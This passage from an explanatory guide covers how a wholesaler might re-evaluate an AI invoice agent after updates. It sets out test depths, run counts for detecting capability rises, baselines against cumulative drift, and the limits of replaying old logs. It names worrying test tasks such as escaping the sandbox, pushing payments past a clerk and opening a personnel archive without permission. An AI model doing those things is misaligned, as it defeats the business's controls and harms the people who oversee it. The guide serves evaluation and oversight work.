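| Depth | What it asks | For the invoice agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | Does the agent still do what it did before? | Rerun the ordinary and forged invoices from the last assessment | New abilities |
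| Targeted capability tests | Can it now do something that this change might enable? | After a scaffold update, try to make it open files outside its sandbox | Effects that nobody thought of |
| Full reassessment | Is the risk still acceptable? | Review all the assumptions and repeat every test, with new elicitation | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out |

A full reassessment needs new elicitation because the old prompts and scaffold may suit only the previous version.

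Regression tests usually consist of tasks the agent already does well, so they detect lost abilities better than new ones. If the assessed version gets 198 of 200 invoices right, a new version can improve on only two. It could be far better at finding passwords in the company's files and still score about 99%. Release rules often have the same bias. AWS recommends that a change pass "documented quality thresholds", but a minimum score doesn't flag an agent that has become more capable.

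The wholesaler therefore needs a second set of tasks that the assessed version mostly fails and where success would be worrying. These could include getting a payment past the clerk in a simulated bank, or opening the personnel archive without permission. For this set, the release rule should set a maximum score.

A single run is not enough to choose which tasks to re-test for losses or gains in ability. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks. It succeeds on about 80 in the first run, and those become the regression set. In the next run, the same agent will succeed on only about 64 of those 80 and on about 16 of the 20 it failed before. These results look like a serious loss and a dangerous gain, even though the agent hasn't changed.

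### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the assessed version succeeds at a worrying task in 20% of attempts, and the wholesaler wants to know if a new version has reached 30%. By the formula used earlier for rare forgeries, again with a two-sided 5% level and an 80% chance of detection, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.7)}{(0.3 - 0.2)^2} \approx 290$$

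runs. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Because the difference appears squared in the denominator, small rises are expensive to detect. A rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,090 runs per version, while a rise to 40% takes only about 80.

With 50 runs per version, the wholesaler would detect the rise from 20% to 30% only about 21% of the time. It might see 10 successes with the old version and 12 with the new one, and conclude that nothing had changed. But the 95% interval for that difference runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 20. Before releasing the new version, the wholesaler should check that the upper end of the interval is below the largest gain it would accept.

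Pairing, which means running both versions on the same tasks, reduces the number. Some tasks are easy for both versions and others are too hard for both, and these cancel out of the comparison. Only gained and lost cases contribute to the difference. If $g$ is the share of gained cases and $l$ the share of lost ones, the number of tasks needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl(g + l - (g - l)^2\bigr)}{(g - l)^2}.$$

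If the two versions' results were unrelated, $g$ would be $0.8 \times 0.3 = 24\%$ and $l$ would be $0.2 \times 0.7 = 14\%$, which gives 290 again. If the versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, $g$ might be 14% and $l$ 4%, which is still a rise of 10 points, but about 133 tasks are enough, with one run of each version per task.

The tasks also need to vary. Running ten tasks 29 times each gives 290 runs, but those runs mainly show how the agent performs on those ten tasks.

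### Small changes that add up

Suppose the wholesaler allows a release without further review if success at the worrying task rises by no more than 5 points. Five changes then raise it by 3 points each:

| Version | Success rate | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the last full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last fully assessed | 20% | – | – |
| After change 1 | 23% | +3 | +3 |
| After change 2 | 26% | +3 | +6 |
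| After change 3 | 29% | +3 | +9 |
| After change 4 | 32% | +3 | +12 |
| After change 5 | 35% | +3 | +15 |

If the wholesaler compares each change only with the previous version, every change passes, but the agent ends up 15 points above the version the assessors approved. If it compares each change with the last fully assessed version, the second change already exceeds the limit, so a full reassessment is due. If the assessors then accept the risk, that version becomes the new baseline. This differs from moving the baseline with each release because the assessors judge the whole risk, not only the latest increase.

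Comparing with the older version also makes the rise easier to detect. An unpaired test needs about 2,900 runs per version to detect the 3-point rise from a single change, but only about 135 to detect the full 15-point rise.

To compare the new version with the old one, the wholesaler must be able to run the old one, so it should keep the code, prompts and tools of the last fully assessed configuration. If the provider has retired the model, the comparison has to rely on stored results. The wholesaler should keep the agent's full answers as well as the scores, so that the current grader can mark the answers from both versions.

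### What old logs can settle about a new model

The invoice agent's logs contain thousands of real cases, which the wholesaler might hope to use instead of new runs. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) works out when this is possible. To assess a new model, the tester gives it the recorded input from the first step of an old case. If the new model responds as the old one did, the log also shows what happened next, so the tester can go on to the second step. Once the new model responds differently, the log no longer shows what would happen next. For example, if the old model looked up a purchase order and the new one e-mails the supplier, the log doesn't contain the supplier's reply.

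Suppose the new model repeats every logged step in 600 of 1,000 cases, and three of those 600 ended in a wrong payment. In the other 400, the log doesn't show what would happen after the new model's first different step. From the log alone, its error rate could be anywhere from 0.3%, if none of those 400 would end in a wrong payment, to 40.3%, if all of them would.

New runs can. The wholesaler could pick 100 of the open cases at random, restore a test copy of its systems to the point where the new model first differed, and let the new model finish. If two of the 100 end in a wrong payment, the estimate for all the cases is

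$$0.003 + 0.4 \times 0.02 = 1.1\%,$$

with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 3.1% if the wholesaler treats the 1,000 cases as representative. This works only if the copy has the same files, conversation history and remaining budget as the original case.

A new model may depart from the logged steps almost immediately. When Zhao and colleagues gave one the inputs from 99 logged cases, it didn't reproduce any of them in full. The old model reproduced all 99 from the same inputs and random seeds, so the differences came from the new model. They tested one replacement in one environment, using fairly small open-weight models, and a close successor might agree more often. But if each step is independent, even a model that agrees with the old one at 95% of steps would match it throughout only 46% of 15-step cases.

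The method also assumes that nothing else has changed since the agent recorded the logs. If a provider has altered a tool without announcing it, the recorded replies no longer show what the new model would receive, even if its actions match those in the logs. Replay also needs the model's complete input at each step, and repeating a run exactly depends on server settings that customers of commercial services usually can't control.

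For a new base model, the wholesaler should therefore plan for new runs from the first step. The old cases can still supply the tasks. If the wholesaler restores the mailbox, ledger and supplier register to their state when an invoice arrived, it can test the new model on real work and compare the result with what the old model did.
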